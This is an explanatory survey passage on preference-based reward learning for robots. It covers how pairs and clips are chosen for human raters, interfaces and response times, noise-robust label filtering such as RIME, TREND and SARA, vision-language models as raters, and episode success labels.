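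The copies can disagree for two reasons. Some pairs differ in an obvious way, such as a fast, rough walk and a slow, smooth one, but the copies have not yet learned which is better. A rater can answer these easily. Other pairs hardly differ, and each copy's prediction depends on accidental details in its own sample of labels. A rater has no basis for choosing between these clips, but the copies may disagree just as much. Such pairs probably become more common as the policy improves and its clips become more alike.

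In the 2017 experiments, choosing pairs by disagreement led to worse results on some tasks than choosing them at random. The comparison used only synthetic labels, so human error can't explain this. The pairs that caused the most disagreement may have been too unusual to represent the robot's behaviour as a whole, but the researchers did not test this. They call their method a crude approximation and suggest choosing pairs by the expected value of the information they would provide.

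### Questions that are informative and easy

In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) criticised volume removal, a method that chooses the question expected to rule out the most candidate rewards. Suppose a household robot has to learn how fast to move, and starts by treating every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second as equally likely to be the right one. With volume removal, the robot may ask the user to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second. A correct answer would eliminate half the candidates, but nobody can see the difference between those two speeds.

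Bıyık and colleagues prove that two identical clips get the best possible score under volume removal. The method works in practice only because its search usually stops at another pair before finding this useless optimum.

They propose choosing the pair with the highest information gain instead:

information gain = H(answer) − average over w of H(answer | w)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and w is a candidate reward. The first term is the learner's uncertainty about what the rater will answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew the rater's reward. This remaining uncertainty is high when the rater can hardly tell which clip is better. A good question has a high first term and a low second term.

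In this constructed example, the learner thinks it equally likely that the rater values speed or caution:

| Clips A and B | Chance of choosing A if the rater values speed | Chance of choosing A if the rater values caution | First term | Second term | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly faster, slightly slower | 55% | 45% | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
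| Much faster, much slower | 95% | 5% | 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| No collision, collision | 98% | 98% | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0 |

Volume removal gives the first three pairs the same score because it measures only how evenly the answers are likely to split. Selecting pairs by the disagreement between copies of the reward model is less prone to this flaw. If every copy predicts 50% for a pair of identical clips, the disagreement is zero, so the method goes wrong only when the copies are overconfident about small differences.

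Bıyık and colleagues tested information gain with 15 people on two simulated tasks, driving a car and tossing an object into a basket, and with 12 people on a real Fetch robot. Each person answered 30 questions per task in random order, half chosen by information gain and half by volume removal, without knowing which were which. They rated the information-gain questions as easier on all three tasks. Volume removal also produced several pairs that people could not tell apart, and the difference from information gain was statistically significant in both simulations.

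After the simulated tasks, participants compared two behaviours, each optimised for the reward that one of the methods had learned. They significantly preferred the behaviour based on information gain. The researchers did not run this comparison on the Fetch robot, because computing the best movements for it would have taken too long.

The study shows that information gain is better than volume removal, but not how it compares with disagreement between reward models or with random selection. In simulations, random questions led to only slightly more wrong answers than information gain did. Participants had also ranked the relevant features by importance beforehand, a step that was meant to make their answers more consistent and that most raters do not take.

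The formula also relies on the learner's model of the rater. If that model includes a preference about grip force, it will predict a confident choice between a gentle grip and a crushing one, even if the two look the same on video. The model would need to account for what the rater can see on the screen as well as what the rater wants.

Information gain can also help decide when to stop asking questions. Bıyık and colleagues score each question by its expected information gain minus a penalty, such as one for the time it takes to answer. They prove that the learner should stop when every remaining question has a negative score.

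### Learning which pairs people can answer

A system can also learn which pairs raters skip. Mu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *CLARIFY*, trained a network to represent each clip as a point in an abstract space. The network moves two clips apart if a rater could choose between them and closer together if the rater skipped the pair. It also groups together the clips that raters preferred. The system then favours pairs at distances where raters have usually given a clear answer, and from these it selects those on which the reward models disagree.

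To measure the effect, Mu and colleagues used a synthetic rater that skips a pair when the returns differ by less than half the average return for a clip of that length. The table shows the share of pairs that this rater could answer. The first two methods differ in how they model the reward, and the third selects pairs by disagreement alone:

| Task | Standard reward model | Preference Transformer | Disagreement | CLARIFY |
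|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a dial | 47% | 44% | 32% | 76% |
| Hammering | 50% | 49% | 13% | 63% |
| Sweeping an object into a hole | 37% | 32% | 26% | 69% |
| Two-legged walking | 36% | 38% | 16% | 47% |

Selecting pairs by disagreement produced the fewest clear pairs on every task, which supports the suspicion that it tends to select close calls. Yet it led to better policies than the standard reward model on all nine tasks in the main comparison, so fewer clear labels can apparently be more useful if they concern the right questions. This comparison is uncertain, though, because the paper reports conflicting results for the standard model. Its success rate for turning a dial is 14% in one table and between 50% and 59% in another.

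Clarity alone is also a poor criterion for choosing pairs. When Mu and colleagues selected only pairs at the distances most typical of clear answers, success fell from 78% to 61% on the dial task and from 68% to 49% on the sweeping task. They suspect that these pairs were too similar to one another. In Metcalf and colleagues' walker study, the pairs with the most agreement were usually not the best for training either.

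Mu and colleagues also ran a small test with people, who answered 100 questions per run about the walking robot:

| Average of three runs | Disagreement | CLARIFY |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs answered | 53% | 63% |
| Labels that matched the benchmark | 67% | 87% |
| Policy's benchmark return | 266 | 421 |

If the second row covers only answered pairs, 100 questions yielded about 55 correct and 8 wrong labels with CLARIFY, compared with 36 correct and 18 wrong with disagreement. Part of this gain follows from choosing easier pairs, on which people make fewer mistakes. In a separate test, people answered a larger share of pairs, and did so more accurately, when the difference in return was larger. The better policies are stronger evidence that CLARIFY helped, although there were only three runs.

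A system that learns from skips may also stop showing raters pairs whose differences matter but are hard to see. If raters keep skipping pairs that differ only in grip force, CLARIFY will place those clips close together and rarely show such pairs again. An extra camera view or a force reading would help more with these pairs than a different selection method.

### How long the clips should be

Longer clips contain more information but take longer to judge. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were much more helpful per clip but much less helpful per frame. Each label covers more behaviour, so it is harder to infer which part of the clip the rater liked when training the reward model.

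Very short clips waste time because raters have to work out what is happening in each one before they can judge it. Suppose this takes two seconds, and judging then takes one second per second of video. Cutting the clips from two seconds to one would reduce the time per answer only from four seconds to three, but would halve the behaviour each answer covers. Christiano and colleagues found that beyond a certain length, judging time rose roughly in proportion to clip length. They chose the shortest clips for which this was true, which were one to two seconds long.

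"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" had people compare short clips. It collected about 100 times as many comparisons as earlier work in which people judged whole trajectories, in less than ten times as much human time. On the robot tasks, comparing single frames instead would have taken many more comparisons to get the same results. In the Atari games, longer clips were often easier to compare because they gave more context.

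The paper reports no measurements of raters' time at different clip lengths, so the best length for other tasks is uncertain. The rule also minimises only raters' time, and a clip can be long enough to understand but too short to show whether a gait is regular or a grasp will hold.

### Ratings, ties and skips

Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because they found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. A rater who gives an early clip 7 out of 10 may later see a much better one and wish they had given the first a 4. This shift in the scale would not affect a direct comparison of the two clips.

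In their experiment, they fitted the reward model either to synthetic comparisons or to each clip's exact return, which is like having a rater who gives perfect scores. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the returns varied so much in size that they were hard to predict. In the Atari games, where the researchers reduced rewards to little more than their sign, neither format was consistently better. Comparisons can therefore be easier to learn from even when scores contain no errors, but the experiment did not measure how well people give scores.

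A comparison can also allow a tie. Bıyık and colleagues add an "About Equal" answer to the Bradley-Terry formula, using a threshold δ for the smallest difference a rater notices:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + R(B) − R(A)))

P(equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) · P(A) · P(B)

With δ = 1, a rater calls two clips of equal return a tie 46% of the time. If A's return is higher by 2, the rater chooses A 73% of the time, calls a tie 22% of the time and chooses B 5% of the time. Without the tie option, the rater would wrongly choose B 12% of the time. In simulations, the tie option reduced wrong answers and sped up learning. But the simulated raters followed the formula the learner assumed, and the researchers did not offer the option to people.

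The reward model learns from ties but not from skipped pairs. If an interface offers only one of these answers, raters have to use it for both meanings. A rater who presses "equal" because the view is blocked can train the reward model to score a hidden failure as highly as a success.

The wording of the question matters too, as the delivery-van experiments showed when they asked about "immediate outcomes" instead of preference.

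### Pointing out what raters might miss

Most of the methods above change which pairs raters see. Lyu and colleagues instead designed an interface, *FARPLS*, to help raters notice more in each pair, because the people they interviewed had overlooked details and struggled to settle on criteria. It adds several aids to the usual two videos:

- Buttons replay key moments, such as collisions, the pick-up and the release.
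- A chart shows the most unusual feature of each clip, such as a very long path, and compares it with the same feature in other clips.
- The system shows varied pairs first, so that raters learn early what the robot can do.
- After every ten or so new pairs, the system repeats an earlier one. It then praises raters who give the same answer and suggests a break to those who don't.

In a trial with 42 people, half used *FARPLS* and half used a plain interface. Each person judged 105 different pairs of clips of a simulated arm moving cans, plus ten repeats to check consistency.

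| Average per person | Plain interface | *FARPLS* |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer on repeated pairs | 79% | 89% |
| Total labelling time | 22.5 minutes | 31.3 minutes |
| Stated confidence (1 to 7) | 4.81 | 5.29 |
| Mental effort (1 to 7) | 3.28 | 3.00 |
| Boredom (1 to 7) | 4.95 | 4.19 |

The differences in consistency, time and boredom were statistically significant, but those in confidence and mental effort were not. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people with the plain interface were overconfident. Of those 21 people, 18 ignored power use and 14 ignored contact force, neither of which the videos show. A single confidence rating at the end of a session therefore seems a poor guide to label quality. The trial did not test whether raters can identify their own doubtful labels if asked after each one.

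Whether the gain is worth the time depends on how the labels will be used. Suppose each rater has a fixed preference for every pair but sometimes gives the opposite answer by mistake. A rater who repeats 79% of their answers then makes mistakes about 12% of the time, and one who repeats 89% does so about 6% of the time. On this rough model, each label at the higher rate carries 43% more information about the rater's preference but takes 39% longer to collect. A researcher who pays by the hour would gain almost nothing, but one who has few clips or needs each label to be reliable would gain more.

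Consistent labels can also be inaccurate. A rater who always prefers the shorter path will choose it even if taking it knocks over a can. The chart could give raters a shared bias, because it draws their attention to statistically unusual features, which may be harmless. Lyu and colleagues did not train a reward model on the labels, so the trial can't show whether the more consistent labels would have produced a better robot.

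The trial also doesn't isolate the effect of the charts and replay buttons. *FARPLS* chose its pairs by its own rules, while the plain interface chose them at random, so the *FARPLS* group's pairs may have been easier to answer consistently. Only that group received messages about its consistency, which may have encouraged people to remember their earlier answers.

### Response time as a sign of strength

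A choice shows which clip a rater prefers, but not how strongly. Ratings and sliders can let raters report this directly, but they complicate the interface and require more effort from the rater. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li et al., 2024) instead uses the time people take to answer, because people tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference.

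Their method relies on the drift-diffusion model from psychology, which describes a decision as a gradual accumulation of evidence:

1. The person spends a fixed time taking in the two options.
2. A running total of evidence starts at zero. It drifts towards the better option at a speed equal to the difference in value, u, while random noise pushes it up and down.
3. When the total reaches a upwards, the person chooses A. When it reaches −a, the person chooses B.

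A large difference in value moves the total quickly to the correct boundary, so the choice is fast and usually right. A cautious person has a higher a and decides more slowly but more consistently. The model gives the same choice probabilities as the Bradley-Terry formula, with 2a as the rationality coefficient, and also predicts the average decision time:

average decision time = (a / u) · tanh(au)

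If a choice of A counts as +1 and a choice of B as −1, the average choice is tanh(au). Dividing it by the average decision time leaves a simple estimate of the strength of preference:

u / a = average choice / average decision time

The table shows why this helps, with a = 1:

| True difference u | A chosen | Average decision time | Average choice / average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 | 0.5 |
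| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 | 2 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 | 4 |

The rater nearly always picks A whether the difference is 2 or 4, so choices alone hardly distinguish the two. But the decision time falls by almost half as the difference grows from 2 to 4, so it can make easy questions like these informative. To combine different pairs, Li and colleagues assume that value is a weighted sum of known features and find the weights by linear regression.

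They tested the method on three existing datasets of human choices and response times. For each participant, they estimated the parameters of the drift-diffusion model, then simulated a system that had a fixed amount of the person's time to find their favourite option. Adding decision times, which exclude the time spent taking in the options, reduced the rate of wrong identifications on all three datasets. Total response times worked about as well.

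Deliberately asking raters about close pairs did worse than the other two main strategies. Raters take longer on these questions, so they answer fewer of them, and the close pairs aren't known in advance. This is another reason not to spend most of a rater's time on hard comparisons.

The simulated people followed the model that the estimator assumes, so the tests can't show how well it works when real people depart from that model. Li and colleagues warn that crowd workers' attention may vary, and suggest using eye tracking to filter out unreliable response times. Learning also affects speed. In the *FARPLS* trial, people took less time per pair as the session went on, which would lead the estimator to overstate the strength of their later preferences. Raters also differ in caution, and because the method estimates u divided by a, a cautious person's preferences look weaker than they are.

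Video adds a further problem because its content arrives over time. A rater can answer quickly if a robot falls at the start of a clip but has to wait if it falls at the end, even if both falls are equally bad. The time needed to take in the options then varies from pair to pair, and the estimator would infer a stronger preference for the other clip when the fall comes early. Starting the clock when the videos end would remove some of this variation, but raters who made up their minds while watching would all seem to decide immediately.

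## Learning methods that expect wrong labels

Better questions and interfaces reduce rater errors but don't eliminate them. Some algorithms therefore look for wrong labels during training or limit the influence of any single label. They usually have only one label per pair and no record of who gave it, so they can't estimate each rater's reliability. Most of them instead treat a label as suspect if it contradicts the reward model's prediction.

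A learning method can detect labels that are likely to be wrong because neural networks tend to learn patterns shared by many examples before they memorise exceptions. If nine labels favour walking over falling and one favours falling, the reward model will probably first learn to prefer walking, and the odd label will conflict with its predictions.

### How RIME filters labels

Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, added such a filter to PEBBLE, one of the algorithms tested in B-Pref. RIME measures the Kullback-Leibler divergence between each label and the reward model's prediction. For a label that picks one clip, this is the same as its cross-entropy loss:

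divergence = −ln P(recorded answer)

An answer that the reward model considers 90% likely has a divergence of 0.11, and one that it considers 10% likely has a divergence of 2.3. At each update, RIME applies two thresholds to all the stored labels:

1. It trains on labels whose divergence is below a lower threshold.
2. It reverses labels whose divergence is above 3 ln 10, or 6.9, and trains on the reversed versions. The reward model gives these answers less than one chance in 1,000.
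3. It leaves out the labels in between, although they can return at a later update.

The upper threshold is fixed, but the lower one changes during training:

lower threshold = −ln ρ + ρ/2 + β · s

Here ρ is the largest loss among the labels that RIME trusted at the last update. Suppose the reward model gives every correct label a probability of at least 70%, so that ρ is 0.36. A reversed label then has a probability of at most 30% and a divergence of at least 1.20. The first two terms of the formula approximate this bound. The last term adds tolerance, because correct labels can also have high losses when the robot starts doing something new. It is the standard deviation of the divergences, s, times a factor β that falls from 3 to 1 during training.

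The argument depends on the reward model already predicting every correct label fairly well. If it gives just one correct label a probability of 30%, ρ rises to 1.20 and the guaranteed minimum divergence for a wrong label falls to 0.36. Correct and wrong labels can then have the same divergence, in which case no threshold separates them.

RIME therefore also gives the reward model a "warm start" before it learns from labels. During PEBBLE's exploration phase, the robot earns a reward for reaching states unlike those it has already visited, and RIME trains the reward model to predict this reward. Cheng and colleagues found that without the warm start, performance dropped sharply when training switched to the reward model learned from labels. The warm start preserves the movements the robot has learned, but it contains no information about which movements people want.

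### Results with random flips and with students

Cheng and colleagues tested RIME on six simulated tasks with a synthetic rater whose labels they flipped at random, at five rates up to 30%. The table shows averages over all five rates, with ten runs each:

| Task | PEBBLE | RIME |
|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking (return) | 692 | 838 |
| Cheetah running (return) | 605 | 602 |
| Four-legged walking (return) | 209 | 416 |
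| Pressing a button (success, %) | 50 | 86 |
| Sweeping an object into a hole (success, %) | 19 | 52 |
| Hammering (success, %) | 26 | 42 |

RIME did much better on most tasks, although results varied widely on some. Each part of the method helped at a 30% error rate. On the button task, the full method succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 65% without the warm start, 51% without reversing labels and 35% without the lower threshold.

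A simpler filter, which drops the labels with the largest losses, did nearly as well as RIME on two of four tasks: four-legged walking and the button task, where it succeeded 74% of the time. However, Cheng and colleagues set the filter to drop up to 30% of the labels, which was exactly the share that was wrong, and researchers who collect labels from people do not know that share.

RIME also needs many labels. The hammering test used 80,000 at the 30% error rate, which would take a person about 107 hours at the 750 labels per hour assumed in the 2018 Atari study. Even with ten times as many labels, RIME failed on the cheetah task with 40% errors and on two-legged walking with 45%.

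Five students with no background in robotics then taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. They knew only the goal, and each gave 100 labels per algorithm without knowing whether a pair came from RIME or PEBBLE. Nearly 40% of their labels contradicted the reward that the 2017 researchers had written for this task. RIME still learned to do consecutive backflips and did much better than PEBBLE.

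RIME had failed on the cheetah task when labels were flipped at random at a similar rate, even with 10,000 labels. The tasks differ, but the contrast suggests that many of the students' "errors" were not random flips. Some may have come from choices between nearly equal options, and others may have reflected a different idea of a good backflip. The hand-written reward is a doubtful standard for judging these errors, since it had produced a less elegant backflip than human choices did.

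### TREND: three reward models and a few demonstrations

A reward model that selects its own training labels can reinforce its own mistakes. In *TREND*, Huang, Levy and colleagues (2025) try to limit this by training three reward models that select labels for one another. The models start with different random weights and receive the labels in different orders, so they should make somewhat different mistakes. In each batch, model 2 trains on the 60% of labels on which model 1 has the smallest losses. Model 2 selects labels for model 3 in the same way, and model 3 selects them for model 1.

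On the hammering task with 40% of labels flipped, about 80% of the labels that passed this selection were correct. Out of 100 labels, 60 of them correct, the method would therefore keep 48 correct and 12 wrong labels, and discard 12 correct and 28 wrong ones.

TREND also uses one to three expert demonstrations of each task. The policy first learns to imitate them, and continues to do so while it trains on the learned reward. Demonstrations make up half of each training batch at first and a quarter later. Wrong labels cannot corrupt the information from the demonstrations, because it does not pass through the reward model.

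Huang and colleagues tested the method on pressing a button, opening a drawer and hammering, with random flips at rates of 20% to 40%. At the highest rate, it succeeded over 80% of the time on all three tasks. On the button task, they also measured the effect of each part:

| Method, with 40% of labels flipped | Approximate success |
|---|---|
| PEBBLE | Fails completely |
| Three reward models | 40% |
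| Three reward models and one demonstration | 90% |

A single demonstration accounts for more than half of the final success rate, but it was not enough by itself. PEBBLE still performed poorly when given the same demonstration.

In another test, each reward model selected labels for itself. On the hammering task, this worked better than using no filter but worse than passing labels between models. The result supports the idea that some errors are specific to one model. It doesn't show that three models can correct an error they share, since the test used only randomly flipped labels.

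### SARA: what preferred clips have in common

Instead of deciding which labels are wrong, *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, by Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, describes a method that reduces the influence of each one. The method, SARA, works as follows:

1. It splits up the pairs and puts the chosen clips in one set and the rejected clips in another. Clips from ties go into both.
2. A neural network turns each clip into a list of numbers.
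3. SARA randomly divides each set into two groups, and a second network summarises each group as a single list.
4. Training makes the two summaries of chosen clips more similar to each other and less similar to the summaries of rejected clips. The groups change in every round, so the networks have to find features that most chosen clips share.
5. After training, SARA summarises all the chosen clips together and keeps the result, z*, fixed.

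The reward at time t is the cosine similarity between z* and the summary of the robot's behaviour up to that point, z(t):

r(t) = cos(z(t), z*)

The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The robot earns more reward the more its behaviour resembles what people chose.

A few wrong labels should have little effect on a summary of hundreds of clips. But splitting up the pairs also loses information. A mediocre walk that beats a fall and loses to a good walk ends up in both sets, just like a clip that tied twice. SARA doesn't record that the mediocre walk was judged better than the fall and worse than the good walk.

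*Similarity as Reward Alignment* reports tests of a method, SARA, on existing human labels for fixed recordings of simulated robots, with a further 0%, 10%, 20% or 40% of the labels flipped at random. SARA's scores remained stable up to 20%, whereas some other methods' scores fell by as much as 73% on individual datasets. At 40%, every method scored worse. Across 24 combinations of task and error rate, SARA's advantage over each comparison method was statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper reports an average gain of 31% over the other methods when 20% of labels were wrong.

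The total error rate depends on both the added flips and how many of the human labels already contradicted the benchmark. If 20% contradicted it before the researchers flipped 20% of all the labels, the total would be 32%.

SARA also has no protection against a bias that affects most labels. If raters usually choose the faster robot, speed will be one of the things the chosen clips share.

Other methods assume that labels conflict because they follow different patterns. *PrefMoE* (2026) trains a reward model made of several specialised "experts" and a component that sets how much each one contributes for a given clip. It is meant for large collections that mix crowd workers' labels with synthetic ones, where a single reward model would have to average conflicting standards.

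The three main methods have faced a narrow range of errors:

| Method | Errors in the tests | Labels from people |
|---|---|---|
| RIME | Random flips, mostly up to 30%; B-Pref's ties, skips and short-sightedness | Five students, one task |
| TREND | Random flips of 20–40%; labels from a vision-language model | None |
| SARA | Random flips of up to 40%, added to human labels | Existing labels for recorded behaviour |

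### Errors that depend on the clips

Real raters are more likely to err on some pairs than on others. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (January 2026), Li, Kethireddy and Das tested whether RIME can handle such errors. They could not test TREND because its code was not public. A synthetic rater labelled pairs from the benchmark reward, and the researchers then made 10% to 40% of the labels wrong in different ways:

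- **Similar clips:** errors fall mostly on pairs whose states and actions are close together. In one version, a neural network first compresses each clip, and the distance is measured between the compressed versions.
- **Large torques:** errors depend on how much the two clips differ in the average size of the robot's torques. In the robot-arm tasks, the movement of the gripper replaces torque.
- **Unsure reward model:** errors fall on the pairs for which the reward model predicts the most similar returns.
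- **Mixtures:** errors fall on pairs with a high weighted sum of two scores, one for similarity or torque and one for the reward model's uncertainty.

The table shows the average final return over five runs with 40% wrong labels. PEBBLE, on which RIME is built, does not filter labels:

| Where the errors fall | Cheetah, RIME | Cheetah, PEBBLE | Two-legged walking, RIME | Two-legged walking, PEBBLE |
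|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 309 | 234 | 120 | 127 |
| Similar clips | 270 | 231 | 360 | 94 |
| Large torques | 114 | 135 | 271 | 88 |
| Unsure reward model | 2 | 188 | 113 | 226 |
| Similar clips and unsure model | 0.04 | 280 | 170 | 141 |
| Large torques and unsure model | 79 | 56 | 90 | 85 |

On the cheetah task, RIME scored 309 with random errors but only 0.04 when the errors fell on similar clips that the reward model was unsure about. The standard deviation of the lower score was 0.08, so the runs collapsed consistently. PEBBLE scored 280 with this second type of error.

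RIME's test is poorly suited to these errors. If the reward model gives both clips a 50% chance, either label has a divergence of 0.69. Cheng and colleagues report that RIME's lower threshold settled at 0.97 on two-legged walking and 0.71 on the button task, so a wrong label on such a pair would pass on both tasks. Errors based on uncertainty alone reverse every label on the closest 40% of pairs, whereas random flips at the same rate leave most labels on any kind of pair correct. The reward model can then learn the wrong order for close pairs, and the filter may start rejecting correct labels. This would explain why RIME collapsed and PEBBLE did not, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Each algorithm's own reward model also determined which labels were wrong, so the two did not receive identical errors.

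Structured errors usually, but not always, harmed RIME more than random ones. Across the walking and running tasks, RIME scored lower with a structured error than with random flips in 65 of 96 comparisons. One type of structured error is designed to escape RIME's test by flipping the labels whose reversal the reward model already rates as most plausible. Even this type did less harm than random flips on two-legged walking.

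RIME often handled errors tied to torque better than random ones. In the button task with 40% wrong labels, it scored 2,907 when errors depended on the gripper's movement and 1,238 when they were random. Li, Kethireddy and Das suggest that errors with an obvious common feature are easier to detect. PEBBLE, which has no filter, scored about the same with both types (252 and 237), which fits this explanation.

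The researchers also compared RIME with three algorithms that do not filter labels: PEBBLE, SURF and RUNE. RIME failed to come first in 94% of conditions on the cheetah task, 63% on two-legged walking and 56% on four-legged walking. These figures make RIME look worse than it was, because four equally good methods would each fail to come first 75% of the time. In the researchers' tables for the three tasks, RIME scored higher than PEBBLE in 54 of 84 conditions with structured errors, but in only 10 of the 28 on the cheetah task. Filtering therefore helped more often than it hurt, but it could also do much worse than no filtering.

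Many of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The researchers also tried several weights for the mixture of torque and uncertainty and reported an "optimum" for each task and error rate. If the "optimum" is the most damaging weight, the comparison exaggerates how harmful that mixture is relative to the others.

### Why errors on near-identical clips cost little

If two clips are nearly identical, they usually have similar returns, so choosing the wrong one is a small mistake. The label also has little effect on the reward model. Suppose the reward is a weight multiplied by the distance a robot covers, and the model has not yet learned the weight. It predicts 50% for every pair, and a label changes the weight in proportion to the prediction error multiplied by the difference in distance:

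- A wrong label on clips that cover 3.0 and 3.1 metres pushes the weight the wrong way by 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05.
- A correct label on clips that cover 1 and 3 metres pushes it the right way by 0.5 × 2 = 1.

Twenty such wrong labels would cancel the correct one. Random flips do more damage because some fall on pairs with large differences.

The robot results support this only in part. On two-legged walking with 40% wrong labels, RIME did three times as well with errors on similar clips as with random errors, but PEBBLE did slightly worse. On hammering and the button task, errors on similar clips harmed RIME more than random errors did. One reason may be that the most similar 40% of pairs includes many that are far from identical. The distance between two clips is also an imperfect measure of how much they differ in quality. Two equally good walks can be far apart if one robot is on its left foot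 and the other on its right, while a small difference in posture can determine whether a robot falls.

### Vision-language models as raters

A vision-language model accepts images as well as text, so it can take the rater's place. The researcher gives it pictures from two clips and a description of the goal, and it names the better one or says that it can't tell. Li, Kethireddy and Das tested three sizes of Qwen 2.5 VL, with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters. In CartPole, the robot has to balance a pole on a cart, and returns closer to zero are better. For comparison, they trained policies on labels with the same rate of random errors:

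| CartPole | 7 billion | 32 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 45.8% | 7.0% | 0.8% |
| Return with the model's labels | −201 | −158 | −46 |
| Return with random errors at the same rate | −2,237 | −22 | −23 |

The smallest model's labels were wrong almost as often as a coin toss, but they worked far better for training the task than labels with random errors at the same rate. Most of its mistakes were on similar images, such as two poles leaning at almost the same angle in opposite directions. Its labels were still useful when one pole was upright and the other was falling. The error rate alone can therefore be a poor measure of how useful a set of labels is.

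The larger models did not show the same advantage, as random errors at their error rates led to better returns. But these results come from single runs, so they can't establish a pattern.

The models did much worse on a task in which a robot arm moves a football into a goal. Their labels were wrong 46%, 36% and 30% of the time, and no policy solved the task. Similar images again caused many of the errors, but sometimes a model missed the decisive fact. In one case, it took a ball that was already in the goal to be out of view.

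Huang and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Flash to label the drawer task for TREND, and 36.4% of the labels were wrong. TREND succeeded about 90% of the time, while an existing method that treats such labels as correct succeeded about 20% of the time, or 40% with a demonstration. On hammering and the button task, where up to half the labels were wrong, TREND also performed poorly.

Much stronger vision-language models have appeared since, so these error rates are probably out of date. Newer models will still have trouble if they receive only still images, which do not show speed, or a single view that hides the outcome.

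### When the reward model judges its own training data

Filtering labels by the reward model's predictions is circular because the model is trained on those same labels. The filter is useful when errors are random and most labels are right, because the model learns the correct order and the filter removes labels that contradict it. If most labels are wrong, the filter removes the correct ones.

The raters in the earlier example, who overvalue speed, choose a fast clip over a better, careful one 62% of the time, and the reward model learns to predict this. If RIME's lower threshold has settled at 0.71, as on the button task, RIME drops every label to which the reward model gives less than a 49% chance. This removes the 38% of labels that favour the careful clip, so all the remaining labels favour the fast one. With each update, the probability that the reward model gives the fast clip rises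 from 62% towards 100%. Once it gives the careful clip less than one chance in 1,000, RIME reverses the correct labels and trains on them as further evidence for the fast clip.

Even without a bias, filtering can distort estimates of how much better one clip is than another. If careful raters choose clip A only 60% of the time, a filter that removes the other 40% of labels as errors makes a small difference look large.

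SURF goes further than RIME by adding the reward model's own confident predictions to the training labels. Li, Kethireddy and Das suggest that this amplifies label errors, and SURF often performed worst of the four algorithms in the 2026 test. TREND's three reward models are less likely to reinforce a mistake that only one of them makes, but they will tend to share any bias in the labels because they all learn from the same raters.

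Information from a source other than the raters can help a method detect wrong labels. TREND uses demonstrations for this, which works provided the demonstrator doesn't share the raters' bias. Knowing which pairs of clips raters tend to mislabel also helps. Li, Kethireddy and Das added this information to RIME on a two-legged walking task where the errors were on pairs of similar clips. When they knew the error rate and removed that share of the pairs, starting with the most similar, the method consistently did better than RIME alone. When the rate was unknown, keeping only the least similar half of the pairs still helped if 30% or 40% of labels were wrong. With human raters, researchers would first have to find out which pairs cause mistakes.

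## Judging whole episodes: success, progress and policy rankings

A clip of one or two seconds rarely shows whether a robot finished its task. Raters can instead watch a complete attempt, called an episode. They can say whether it succeeded, mark the moments when the robot made progress or a mistake, or compare it with another policy's attempt at the same task. Researchers mostly turn success labels and progress marks into training signals, and use comparisons to decide which policy is best.

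### Success or failure

DeepMind's Interactive Agents Group collected success labels on a large scale in *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020). Its agents control a simulated robot in the Playroom, a set of virtual rooms full of toys and furniture. One player, the setter, gives an instruction such as "take the white robot and place it on the bed", and another, the solver, tries to carry it out. People or agents can play either role, and an episode lasts at most two minutes. Raters skipped back and forth through recordings, labelled each one successful or unsuccessful, and marked when success first occurred.

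The group checked the labels by having several people rate some of the episodes and treating the majority answer as correct. Individual labels matched the majority 87.6% of the time for human solvers and 91.9% for human setters, whose instructions had to fit the prompt and the room. The figures for agents were similar. Raters may have disagreed because they weren't paying attention or because the task was ambiguous, for example about how close counts as "near". The group did not try to separate these causes.

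These percentages overstate how often two raters would agree, because each rater's label counts towards the majority it is compared with. If one of three raters dissents, two thirds of the labels match the majority, but only one of the three pairs of raters agrees.

A high match is also easy to achieve when most episodes succeed. Raters judged that people completed over 90% of their tasks, so always answering "successful" would usually be right. The group therefore also used balanced accuracy, which averages the share of successes labelled correctly and the share of failures labelled correctly. Always giving the same answer scores 50% on this measure. Additional human ratings scored 90.2% across people's and agents' episodes.

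Success labels teach an agent little if it almost never succeeds. A label carries at most as much information as its entropy, which is 0.99 bits when an agent succeeds 57% of the time and 0.01 bits when it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts. The group therefore trained its agents to imitate people before considering training on human judgements. Its best agent, which also practised with a simulated partner, succeeded in 57% of episodes, compared with 20% for an agent trained only by imitation.

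A success label covers the whole episode, so the training algorithm has to infer which actions contributed to the outcome. Physical Intelligence's π\*0.6 (2025), a policy for real robots, uses a value function to estimate how far the robot is from success. People label each attempt a success or a failure. Each step subtracts one point, and a failure brings a large extra penalty, so one wrong label can distort the estimated value of every step in the episode. Training makes an action more likely if it leaves the robot closer to success than expected.

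Researchers can also train a model on success labels to take the raters' place. DeepMind's group trained such an evaluator on episodes of people following instructions. Its balanced accuracy was 82% on other episodes by people but only 62% on those of the best agent, whose behaviour it had not seen in training. Robometer, the visual reward model in the drawer experiment, was similarly unreliable on an important kind of failure. The average scores from DeepMind's evaluator still distinguished better agents from worse ones.

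### Marks of progress and error

Marks within an episode give the learner more detail about what helped. In reward sketching, which Cabi and colleagues introduced for robot arms in 2019, a rater draws a curve of the robot's progress throughout a video. A reward model learns from these curves to score new recordings.

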